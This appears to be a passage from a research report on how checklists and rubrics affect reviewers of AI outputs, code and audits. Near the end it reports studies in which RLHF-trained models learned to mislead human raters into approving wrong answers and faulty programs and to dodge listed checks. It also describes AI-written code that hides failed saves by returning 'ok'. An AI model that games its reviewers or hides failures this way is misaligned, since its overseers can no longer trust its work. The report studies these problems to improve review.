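share of sound outputs passed = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of sound outputs (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. The checklist rejects the other 40% or so, although no single check looks unreasonable.

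| Number of checks | Each wrongly fails 1% | Each wrongly fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% pass | 77% pass |
| 10 | 90% pass | 60% pass |
| 20 | 82% pass | 36% pass |

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the ten checks together might catch 45 of them. But if each check wrongly fails 5% of sound outputs, the ten together would also reject about 381 of the 950 sound ones, so roughly nine out of ten rejections would be mistakes. To reject no more than 5% of sound outputs in total, each check could wrongly fail only about one in 200.

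If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of sound outputs, and their mistakes are independent, about 60% of sound outputs pass all ten. Real mistakes are rarely independent. The share could be as high as 95% if all ten checks fail the same outputs, perhaps because those are written in an unusual style, or as low as 50% if no two checks fail the same one. Allowing one failed check would raise the 60% to 91%, but would also pass any faulty output that only one check can catch.

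Asgari, Ying and colleagues tested such lists in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (October 2026). Their judges were AI models from Anthropic's Claude family, so the results apply to human reviewers only by analogy. In the main experiment, the judges checked reports on the security of invented computer systems, some with planted errors. Using six checks written by a researcher, the judges passed about 96% of the correct reports and caught all the faulty ones. Using twelve checks written by an AI, they also caught all the faulty reports, but passed only 4% of the correct ones.

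The difference arose because many of the AI's checks required things that nobody had asked the report to contain, such as advice on how to fix a problem. Depending on the rubric, between 2% and 100% of correct reports passed, while replacing one judge with another usually changed that share by only a few percentage points. A manager whose reviewers reject too much might therefore examine the checklist before blaming them.

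Adding well-chosen checks helped the AI judge catch more faulty reports without changing the share of correct reports that passed. It caught 52% of the faulty reports with two of the hand-written checks, 74% with four, and all of them with six. With no list, the same judge passed every report that left out a finding. The doctors who reviewed drafted messages had similar trouble with missing warnings. For the AI judge, at least, a specific check solved the problem.

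Asgari and colleagues also used 160 AI answers and summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. The last column, calculated from their results, gives sensitivity (*d′*):

| What the AI judge used | Faithful outputs passed | Unfaithful outputs caught | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, one overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 2.0 |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 2.2 |
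| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 1.9 |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 1.4 |

Three checks worked about as well as an overall verdict, or slightly better. Adding more checks mainly made the judge reject more outputs, and with ten checks the judge was worse at telling the two kinds of output apart. One check, which forbade any conclusion that the source didn't directly support, rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions. This was because answering from several passages usually requires some inference, which the people who labelled the answers had accepted.

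When the judge read the same ten requirements as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful outputs. The wording of the requirements hadn't changed, but one doubtful item no longer decided the result.

In one of the security experiments, asking an AI to improve a bad checklist made it much worse. The AI added requirements that weren't part of the task, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Of the 186 checks that AI models deleted across the experiments, 78 had caught an error that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever wrongly failed a correct output. These results apply more directly to people, since a team that writes checklists for human reviewers may well ask an AI to tidy them.

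### Agreement without accuracy

Teams often judge a rubric by how much its users agree, because they can measure agreement without knowing the right answers. But a clear rule can make people agree on something wrong. If a rubric defined a complete answer as one with at least three paragraphs, reviewers would all agree on which answers were complete, but many of their verdicts would be wrong.

Han and Kim (2026) looked for this effect in *Agreement Without Alignment*, another October 2026 paper whose judges were AI models. Five models from three companies used rubrics to score news summaries, medical conversations and other dialogues. Han and Kim found the rubric clauses the models disagreed on most and had an AI editor rewrite them to make them clearer. They then compared the models' scores with existing human ratings.

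With clearer clauses, agreement among the models on the news summaries rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale that, like kappa, allows for chance. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with a plausible range from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two sets of material, clearer clauses had no reliable effect on either kind of agreement.

For comparison, the editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. On the summaries, these changes hardly raised agreement among the models, but they brought the models' scores slightly closer to the human ratings than the targeted changes did. The same was true of all three sets of material, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

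Human reviewers might respond differently to a clearer rubric, because they can ask what a clause is for and bring their own knowledge to it. The translation results are a reason for caution, though, because ESA raters agreed with one another more than MQM raters did but marked fewer of the planted errors. To test whether a new rubric helps its reviewers, a team would need to include some outputs with known faults and some known to be sound, and count the misses and false alarms before and after the change.

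## Reviewing AI-written code

In a code review, developers read a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. They look for faults and for code that colleagues will struggle to understand or change later. Since the 1990s, software engineers have compared ways of reviewing by giving reviewers documents or programs with known faults and counting how many they find.

### Two faults in one function

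Suppose a company gives customers 30 days from the issue date to pay an invoice. It charges a 5% late fee if the invoice is still unpaid more than 30 days after the due date. An AI system writes this function for unpaid invoices:

```python
def set_late_fee(invoice, today):
    if (today - invoice.issued).days > 30:
        invoice.late_fee = 0.05 * invoice.amount
    try:
        save(invoice)
    except Exception:
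        pass
    return "ok"
```

The function sets the fee, tries to save the invoice and returns "ok". The two lines beginning with `except` make the program ignore any error that occurs while saving, which programmers call swallowing an error. If the database is down, the fee isn't saved, but the function still returns "ok".

A reviewer can catch the swallowed error with a yes/no question that suits almost any program: "If saving fails, does the function report it?" A similar question can catch a missing input check ("Does the function confirm that the invoice has a date before using it?"). An experienced developer may spot the swallowed error without a checklist, because an `except` followed by `pass` is a familiar warning sign.

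The other fault is in the first condition, which counts from the issue date instead of the due date. An invoice issued on 1 March is due on 31 March, so the fee should start on 1 May, but this function adds it on 1 April. The code runs, its arithmetic is right and it looks like thousands of other date calculations, so even an experienced reviewer, with or without a general checklist, would miss the fault unless they knew the company's rule.

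Someone who knows the rule can also turn it into a yes/no item, such as "Does the fee start 30 days after the due date?" But that item is useful only for this function, and somebody has to write it from the company's policy. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers at work and found that they compare a change with the solution they expected. A reviewer who doesn't know what the code is for has little to compare it with.

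### Checklists against scenarios

The best-known experiments on reading techniques used requirements documents, which describe what a program must do, rather than code. Porter, Votta and Basili (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995) tested 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*).

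Each team inspected two documents, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, all real mistakes made while people wrote or adapted the documents. Reviewers read alone for up to two hours, then met as a team to pool what they had found.

All the reviewers received a list of fault types, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. One group received nothing else. A second group also had a checklist of general questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the third group, each member of a team followed a different scenario, a set of steps for finding one class of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

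The table shows the average share of known faults that teams reported:

| | List of fault types only | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water levels | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water levels | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best and the checklist did worst in every row. Among the students, the difference between the checklist and the fault list alone could have been due to chance. Among the professionals, it was statistically significant, although each method's result comes from only four inspections.

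The checklist was apparently too vague to help. A reviewer who reads "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" still has to decide what counts as clear and how to check for it, so Porter and Votta classify checklists as nonsystematic. In this report's terms, such a list looks analytic but leaves most of the judging to intuition. The scenarios replaced some of the checklist's questions with procedures, but Porter and Votta estimate that they covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did.

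The scenario teams also divided the work among their members, whereas three people with the same checklist could easily find the same faults. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the procedures from the benefit of dividing the work. Teams that had used scenarios were not allowed to go back to another method, so three of the professionals' four scenario inspections took place in the second round, after practice. The researchers found no significant difference between rounds, but with twelve inspections they could have missed one. They also did not compare false alarms, so we don't know whether the scenarios changed how often reviewers flagged sound passages.

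The team meetings did not increase the total number of faults reported. Professionals found another 5.0% of the faults during the meetings, but their final reports omitted 6.7% that one of them had already noted privately. Colleagues may have talked the reviewer out of reporting these faults, or the reviewer may have forgotten why they had objected.

Other researchers did not always get the same result. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the comparison independently in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no evidence that scenarios worked better.

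### Experiments with code

Results for code are just as mixed. Oliver Laitenberger, Khaled El Emam and Thomas Harbich (2001) compared checklists with perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer examines the code from the viewpoint of someone who will use it, such as a tester. In three studies with a total of sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom, teams using perspective-based reading found more faults than teams using a checklist, with less effort per fault.

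Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood (2003) got nearly the opposite result with object-oriented programs. These programs spread the code for one task over many files, so a reviewer may have to read several to see a single fault. Their student reviewers used a checklist, wrote a summary of what each part of the code did, or followed a typical use of the program through the code. The checklist was the most effective, but Dunsmore and colleagues still recommended combining methods because each had its own strengths. Their checklist included items on features specific to object-oriented code, which may explain why it did better than the general questions in the requirements experiments.

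Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?*, had developers review three code changes with no guidance, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that also led them through the review step by step. The guided checklist seemed to help more on a simple change and the ordinary checklist on a complex one, but the researchers found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance. Most participants had little or no experience of code review and found few faults under any condition, so the trial is weak evidence about experts.

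In *Less is More* (2022), Larissa Braz and colleagues tested whether a security checklist helps code reviewers more than simply asking them to focus on security. In the study, 150 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code that contained a security vulnerability. Those asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find it as those who weren't. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the change and its vulnerability.

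Being told what to look for could also explain much of the benefit in the other experiments. The scenarios gave each person one class of fault to look for, and the perspectives one set of concerns. "Look for security faults" is more specific than a general instruction to reason, which made no significant difference when Isler and Yilmaz gave people trick questions. But this explanation is inferred from separate studies, and it doesn't account for Lanubile and Visaggio's result.

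The order in which files are displayed can also affect which faults reviewers find. In an experiment by Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with faults in two files. The odds of finding one fault were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first, but position made no difference for the other. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research in which reviewers with a larger working memory found more of the faults that were spread over several places, and larger and more complex changes made reviews worse. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study in which developers often judged unfamiliar code by familiar patterns or recent experience.

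### How faults in AI-written code differ

Familiar patterns help reviewers less if AI systems make different mistakes from people. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared code from both on more than 500,000 programming tasks. They took functions that people had written for nearly 17,000 public projects and had three AI models write functions from the same short descriptions. Programs called static analysers then searched all the code for known kinds of fault without running it.

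The table gives the share of functions with at least one reported defect or security vulnerability:

| Author | Python, defect | Python, vulnerability | Java, defect | Java, vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

ChatGPT had the lowest defect rate in Python and Qwen-Coder the lowest in Java, both below the rate for people. Vulnerabilities were more common in all three models' code than in people's, although the gap was small for Qwen-Coder's Python. The AI functions were much shorter, averaging 4 to 7 lines in Python compared with nearly 13 for people, so the difference in vulnerabilities per line is larger than the difference in the table.

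The kinds of fault differed more clearly. People's Java code was often too complicated, and their Python code often accessed parts of a program meant to be private. AI models left in unused inputs and lines that print debugging messages. Each model also produced between 7,318 and 13,419 cases of Python code that could let an attacker run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 for people.

Some of this may come from how the researchers asked for the code. Qwen-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder received each function's list of inputs along with its description, and their Python code had 213,264 and 111,703 unused inputs, respectively. ChatGPT received only the description, and its code had 32,992. A model may leave a required input unused if it has to write the function without access to the project that needs that input.

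The models are also old. The ChatGPT model dates from April 2023, and developers now use much stronger ones that can read a whole project. The figures are more useful as evidence that an AI system can have its own pattern of faults than as a guide to what reviewers will find today. A static analyser can't detect the late-fee function's wrong date either, because it has no access to the company's rule. The study doesn't address how often AI systems write code that is technically sound but does the wrong thing.

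### How people review it

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied how people review AI-written code in ordinary work. They collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 public projects. A person began the review in 116,874 conversations about code submitted by a person and in 6,519 about code submitted by an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out programming tasks.

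Conversations about the agents' code were 11.8% longer, but the absolute difference was small. They averaged about 1.97 comments, compared with 1.76 for human-written code. The count includes the agent's own replies, so it doesn't measure how hard the human reviewer worked. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate change. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't. Most of the remaining turns had little to do with faults in the code.

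Longer conversations did not lead to more corrections. After the first round of human comments, 47.6% of conversations about human-written code ended with a related change, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. Later exchanges also led to changes in the agents' code, but less often as the discussion went on. Reviewers may have given up on the agent and fixed the code elsewhere, or closed the submission, which the researchers counted as no change.

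Questions about what the code was for, or why the author had written it that way, also made up a smaller share of human reviewers' opening comments on AI-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). These questions are the most likely to expose code that works as written but does the wrong thing. Reviewers may ask an agent fewer of them because they set the task themselves and already know its purpose, or because they doubt that the agent's explanation would be useful, but we can't tell which from the data.

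The study doesn't show whether reviewers miss more faults in AI-written code, because nobody planted faults in these projects or counted the ones that reviewers passed. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers identified authors by their accounts, so a developer who pastes in AI-written code under their own name counts as a human author.

### A checklist for hidden failures

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) proposes a 15-item checklist for AI-written code. It covers one class of fault, code that hides its own failures, as the late-fee function does when it returns "ok" after a failed save. Parris suspects that training encourages such code. Human raters mark a program down more for crashing than for returning a poor result, so a model may learn to avoid visible failure. His study measures how common the pattern is but doesn't test whether training causes it.

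Some of the items, put as questions, are:

| Item | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the code report success after an important step has failed? | Scanner |
| Does it swallow errors? | Scanner |
| Do the tests cover failures as well as normal use? | Scanner |
| Do two versions of the same logic behave differently? | Person |
| Can someone trace each output back to its source? | Person |

Each checklist item gets one of three answers. "Pass" means the code fully meets the requirement. "Fail" means it doesn't, and the reviewer must give the file and line and describe the problem. "Unknown" means nobody can tell without running the code or learning more about its setting.

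The third answer, "unknown", is useful because a reviewer who is unsure and has only two options must guess, and a guess recorded as a pass looks the same as a real check. For critical systems, Parris recommends treating "unknown" as a failure until a person has investigated. His scanner always marks the two items reserved for people as "unknown", so under that rule no file could pass without human review. Teams that require a pass on all 15 items would also reject some sound code, since small error rates add up over many items.

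Parris ran the scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. It found 0.435 serious issues per file in the AI files and 0.242 in the human ones. The clearest difference was on the item for swallowed errors, which the AI files failed 263 times and the human files 185 times. The two groups were close on most other items, and the human-written code did worse on unsupervised background tasks. Parris notes that some of the patterns the scanner flagged may be intentional.

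This partly agrees with Cotroneo and colleagues. In their Python sample, people's code failed to check for exceptional conditions 13,157 times, compared with 1,539 for ChatGPT's. The two studies describe different faults, because a program can ignore an error or catch it without reporting it. Catching errors indiscriminately was also among the most common faults in people's Java code, so it isn't a reliable sign of AI authorship.

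Parris's work does not show that people find more faults with the checklist. He tested it with an automatic scanner and reports no trial comparing reviews done with and without it. The list is at least specific, which counts in its favour because general questions have a poor record. But none of its 15 items would lead a reviewer to the wrong date in the late-fee function, and a reviewer who had just completed all of them might be less inclined to look for it.

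In a separate test, Parris gave an AI model some files from private business software that developers had built with AI tools. The scanner had failed 15 items across two of the files, and the model passed all 15. He takes this as a sign that AI reviewers overlook hidden failures, but he does not show that all 15 were real faults, so the scanner may have been too strict on some.

### Specifications as an external standard

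The reviewer of the late-fee function has no statement of what the code should do. A written specification provides one. Some specifications are executable, meaning a computer can run them as tests. One for the late fee might read: "Given an unpaid invoice due on 31 March, when the date is 15 April, then there is no late fee." The function would fail this test because 15 April is 45 days after the issue date.

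Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself. If related models write and review the code, they may share gaps in knowledge. He tested this in three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted fault per function. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification.

Anthropic's Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. It did less well on the five faults that broke a professional convention. It found three of them in all five runs and a fourth in four runs. It never found the fifth, a function that used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known values. In all five runs it raised a different concern about that function and declared the code correct.

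In the third experiment, four AI reviewers from several companies examined five more functions of this kind. They found the fault in 57 of 100 runs:

| Planted fault | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Forbidden code as a patient's main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
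| Wrong check on a ship's identity number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The code swapped the fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft. Claude missed the fault and stated in every run that the swapped figures were the official rule. Using Gemini, a reviewer from another company, helped with this fault because it got the rule right, but all four models missed the diagnosis code fault.

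The executable specifications caught every fault in all three experiments, but Zietsman acknowledges that they had an unfair advantage, because each one targeted a known fault. A company writing specifications in advance would leave some cases out. The result still shows how much a review depends on a written statement of the code's purpose. In the first attempt at the second experiment, the code comments happened to state the professional conventions, so the AI reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to replace those comments before he could test a review without a specification.

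Written specifications don't make AI reviewers reliable. Zietsman cites research in which models given written requirements often rejected correct code, especially when prompted to reason at greater length. An executable test avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on a reviewer's interpretation, but it will enforce a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one.

These experiments had no human reviewers, so they can't show how much a specification would help one. Someone who has worked in aviation might spot the swapped fuel reserves at once, while most programmers would probably have to look the rule up.

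## Fraud checklists in financial auditing

A financial audit is an independent check on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Auditors also have to consider whether managers have falsified the accounts. Many audit firms give them a standard list of warning signs, known as red flags, such as pay that depends on aggressive sales targets.

Fraud is rare, so most auditors have had little chance to learn what it looks like. Many checklists also draw on published auditing standards, so managers planning a fraud can find out which signs auditors will look for and try to avoid them. The wrong date in the late-fee function, by contrast, was unintentional.

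A list of red flags divides the judgement into yes-or-no questions but may not explain how to combine the answers into an overall judgement. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags* criticised the American standards of its time for giving no guidance on how to measure or combine the flags. An auditor may therefore complete the whole checklist and still judge the risk by general impression.

### Lower ratings in fraud cases

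Later research often starts from an experiment Karen Pincus published in 1989. She had auditors assess the risk of fraud with or without a red-flag questionnaire, using one case that involved fraud and one that did not. Wood, in *Impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect when assessing fraud*, reports that the questionnaire made no significant difference in the case without fraud. In the fraud case, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who did not.

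The result suggests that the questionnaire made auditors less sensitive, meaning worse at telling the case with fraud from the case without it. If it had only made them harder to alarm, their ratings should have fallen in both cases. But the ratings in the case without fraud may already have been too low to fall much further.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, had 69 auditors rate the risk and plan the audit for a real fraud case that had led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and others had none. The researchers also gave some of the 69 a standard audit programme (a ready-made set of procedures), and compared all the plans with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

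Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective procedures for finding the fraud, and they were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective procedures either, but they were more inclined to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers the rating could therefore do harm partly by making auditors less likely to ask for help. Asare and Wright used only a fraud case, so their results can't show whether the checklist would also have lowered the risk rating for an honest company.

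Other experiments have found that checklists do no harm, or that they help. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) summarises several. In one from 1997, auditors with a checklist judged the probability of management fraud no better than auditors without one, although a more advanced computer system helped them distinguish fraud from non-fraud. In another, from 2006, auditors with a questionnaire found more weaknesses in a company's internal controls, which are its safeguards against error and fraud. That task may suit a list better because each weakness is a finding by itself, so the auditor doesn't have to combine many uncertain signs into one rating.

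### Unlisted signs and irrelevant facts

Pincus suggested two reasons for her result. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant signs, perhaps because they neglected any that weren't listed. Auditors without it may have concentrated on the bad signs, while the questionnaire made its users consider good and neutral ones too. Her results did not show whether either explanation was right. Researchers could test for neglect by listing one serious sign, omitting an equally serious one, and counting how often auditors with and without the list noticed each.

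The idea that neutral answers weaken a bad one resembles the dilution effect in psychology, in which irrelevant facts reduce the influence of relevant ones. Suppose an auditor rates one sign 9 out of 10 for suspicion and six harmless facts 5 each. If the auditor averages the scores, the result is only 5.6, even though none of the six facts is evidence of honesty.

Wood's related explanation is that auditors compare a client with their mental picture of a fraudulent company and count any mismatch as a sign of honesty, even one that has nothing to do with fraud. A list of red flags describes a fraudulent company, so it may encourage this comparison.

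She tested the idea on 140 senior auditors from Big Four firms, with an average of 38 months' experience. They rated an invented textbook publisher's risk of fraud from 0 to 9. In the riskier version of the case, much of the managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals, and executives from the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. Some auditors also read six facts that partners and managers had rated as irrelevant to fraud, such as the company's decision to cancel one of its 11 holidays. About half of the auditors had a list of 19 red flags to tick. Their average ratings were:

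| Company | List | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | Yes | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Riskier | No | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |
| Less risky | Yes | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Less risky | No | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |

On average, the irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the list by 0.63 points and raised the ratings of auditors without it by 0.15. This is weak evidence of dilution. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. In the more usual two-tailed test, *p* would be about 0.08. Part of the difference comes from the auditors without a list, who for some reason rated the riskier company higher when they had read the irrelevant facts.

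Wood's figures don't repeat the Pincus result, although she concludes that the list impaired the auditors' judgement. When auditors had only relevant facts, those with the list rated the riskier company higher than those without it. When they also had irrelevant facts, the two groups rated it almost the same. List users also distinguished more clearly between the two companies, with ratings that differed by 1.42 points with only relevant facts and 1.68 with irrelevant ones added, compared with 0.46 and 1.23 for auditors without a list. This advantage could be due to chance, but the figures give no reason to think that the list made auditors worse at recognising a risky client.

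Wood added irrelevant facts to the case but kept the list the same length, so her experiment doesn't directly test whether many harmless answers on a list weaken one serious answer. To test that, researchers would have to keep the case the same and add harmless items to the list.

### When the list is finished

A reviewer who has completed a checklist may feel that the inquiry is complete, even for questions that weren't on the list. The experiment by van Rinsum and colleagues comes close to testing this, although it didn't involve fraud. They had 55 auditors at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands judge two aggressive accounting methods that broke no explicit rule, one for the falling value of a patent and the other for the income from a construction contract.

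Half of the auditors first completed a checklist of required disclosures. The accounts contained every item that applied, but the checklist was irrelevant to whether the accounting methods were acceptable. Auditors who had completed it still found both methods more acceptable. On an eleven-point scale, they rated the patent method 6.22 and the construction method 5.78, while the other auditors rated both 4.21. The effect was stronger when management had hired the auditor than when an independent audit committee had.

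The result fits the idea that completing a checklist makes auditors feel they have investigated enough, but it could also be a form of dilution, with each "yes" acting as an irrelevant reassurance. The auditors marked an average of two or three items on each list as missing, and those who marked more were no stricter about the accounting. This is slight evidence against dilution, because auditors who gave fewer "yes" answers should have been less reassured and therefore stricter. However, fewer than thirty people used the list, so the researchers could easily have missed such a pattern.

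The journal version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2017), proposes that the list puts auditors in a less critical state of mind, which makes them more likely to favour the client. But in the 2013 version, all the groups said on average that they had looked critically at the accounting. The researchers designed the two cases to have no single correct answer, so the lenient ratings weren't necessarily wrong. Still, a list irrelevant to the question raised the ratings by one and a half to two points.

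Auditors don't always use a checklist to decide when to stop searching. For *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding asked 20 experienced auditors in Sydney to think aloud while they looked for the main audit risks in 124 pages about a wine producer. Most of those given an optional 20-item checklist ignored it, and a few used it to review their work at the end.

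The auditors mainly built a picture of the business and kept reading until nothing seemed inconsistent. They generally found fewer than half of the seven main risks. Those who relied more on this method tended to find more risks (a correlation of 0.45), but when White and Harding split the group in half, the half that relied on it more found slightly fewer on average (2.78 compared with 3.36). The experiment doesn't show whether the method works better than others. An auditor who must complete and file a checklist may also treat it very differently from one who is free to ignore it.

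### Asking how managers would commit fraud

Asare and Wright recommend that auditors reason more strategically when the risk of fraud is high. This means considering what the managers want, how they could falsify the accounts to get it and how they might hide this from an auditor. Managers who expect the auditor to check one set of transactions, for example, may put the false entries somewhere else.

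A prompt can encourage some of this reasoning. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* describes an experiment in which auditors who had to link a client's red flags and unusual figures to its managers' goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks. Auditors still used the red flags, but the prompt made them think about what the flags could mean together. Identifying more risks may not be enough to find the fraud, since the auditors in the Asare and Wright experiment who rated the risk higher didn't plan better procedures.

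The American Accounting Association's *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks*, which summarizes a review of studies from 2017 to 2023, reports that auditors can perform worse when they use technology to structure their brainstorming sessions. It also finds that successful fraud detection often depends on outside information such as industry benchmarks.

NC State University describes research covering 20 years in which the most useful benchmark was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. Two others were poor indicators and in some periods didn't work at all. Wood's list included "unusually rapid growth in revenue or profitability", which left the auditor to decide what was unusual. An item on how far the company's growth exceeded its industry's would give the auditor something to measure.

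Even one well-chosen cue can help auditors detect deception. *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2016) tested experienced auditors on what chief executives said during conference calls. The auditors were less accurate about companies that had committed fraud than about those that hadn't, unless the researchers first told them that negative emotion is a sign of deception.

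### Uniform coverage and a record of the work

Audit firms also use checklists for reasons that have little to do with accuracy on a single case. A checklist makes every auditor consider the same items, which helps most with less experienced staff. It also leaves a record that a partner or an inspector can examine later. An auditor who relies on a sense that everything fits may be right but has less evidence to offer if somebody challenges the decision.

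*On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* (Boritz and Timoshenko, 2014) argues that the experiments make checklists look worse than they need to be. Some of the criticism concerns generic lists whose users combine the answers by their own judgement. Boritz and Timoshenko recommend adapting the list to the client and task, and combining the answers with a formal rule. Wood similarly suggests that the list could calculate the first risk rating from the auditor's answers.

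The highway engineers' results support this part of the argument, because much of their formulas' advantage seems to have come from consistency. But a firm needs to know how much weight to give each red flag, which is hard to learn when confirmed frauds are rare. Wood's other suggestion, to have the senior auditor complete the list and a manager judge the risk, avoids this problem. It draws on an earlier study, which had found that experienced managers and partners weren't influenced by irrelevant facts.

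An auditor's wish for a defensible record can distort the audit. Van Rinsum and colleagues quote the European Commission's summary of a public consultation, in which businesses complained that auditors were concentrating on checklists to satisfy inspectors. A completed checklist can also give an auditor a respectable reason to accept what the client wants, because it shows that the auditor asked the standard questions even if the conclusion is wrong.

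### When the comparison carries over to AI outputs

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the details of the case before the auditors saw it, so they could measure how a checklist affects auditors but not how managers change their behaviour once they know what is on it.

An AI model can adapt to a checklist without seeing it. Training a model on marks from a rubric or on people's approval rewards anything that raises those marks or that approval, including signs of quality without the quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that this kind of training barely made the models of the time more accurate, but people became 24 percentage points more likely to approve wrong answers to reading questions and 18 points more likely to approve faulty programs. The programs also contained fewer of the common errors that people check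 for.

A model can also avoid the items on a list if it is told what they are, as o1-Pro did with the signs in the experts' guidebook to AI writing. Work can satisfy a rubric and still be wrong, as when the AI grader gave marks to incorrect mathematics because it followed the expected steps.

How closely a review resembles a fraud audit depends partly on how easily an output can meet the criteria without being good. Invented citations can easily satisfy "Does the answer cite its sources?", but "Does each cited paper exist and support the claim?" is much harder to satisfy dishonestly or by accident if the reviewer looks up the papers. A model trained to pass the harder check would have to get more of its citations right.

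Dilution is a danger mainly when the reviewer combines many answers into an overall impression. In the brief on three companies' results, eight correct figures could make a wrong one seem less serious to a reviewer who gives the page a mark out of ten. They would make no difference if she had to return any brief with a wrong figure. But she might still treat nine correct figures as proof that the explanation beside them was sound, especially if she rarely saw a faulty brief.

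## Combining itemised checks with an overall judgement

After a reviewer has noted what is right and wrong with an output, someone has to turn those observations into a verdict, either by applying a fixed rule, such as adding up the marks, or by weighing everything in their head. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two methods in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about psychologists' forecasts of outcomes such as success in training and return to crime. He found about twenty studies that compared clinicians with statistical rules at predicting the same outcomes, and the clinicians did better in hardly any of them.

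### Rules and impressions

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count discussion among colleagues as informal judgement. By their definition, a committee that reaches a verdict by discussion is still combining the evidence by impression. Fixed rules usually did at least as well as experts in the studies that Kahneman and Klein cite. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average.

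Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. In each study, experts had combined test scores, interview ratings and similar information in their heads, and a rule had combined much the same information by arithmetic. The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with what happened later:

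| Outcome | Combined by rule | Combined by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

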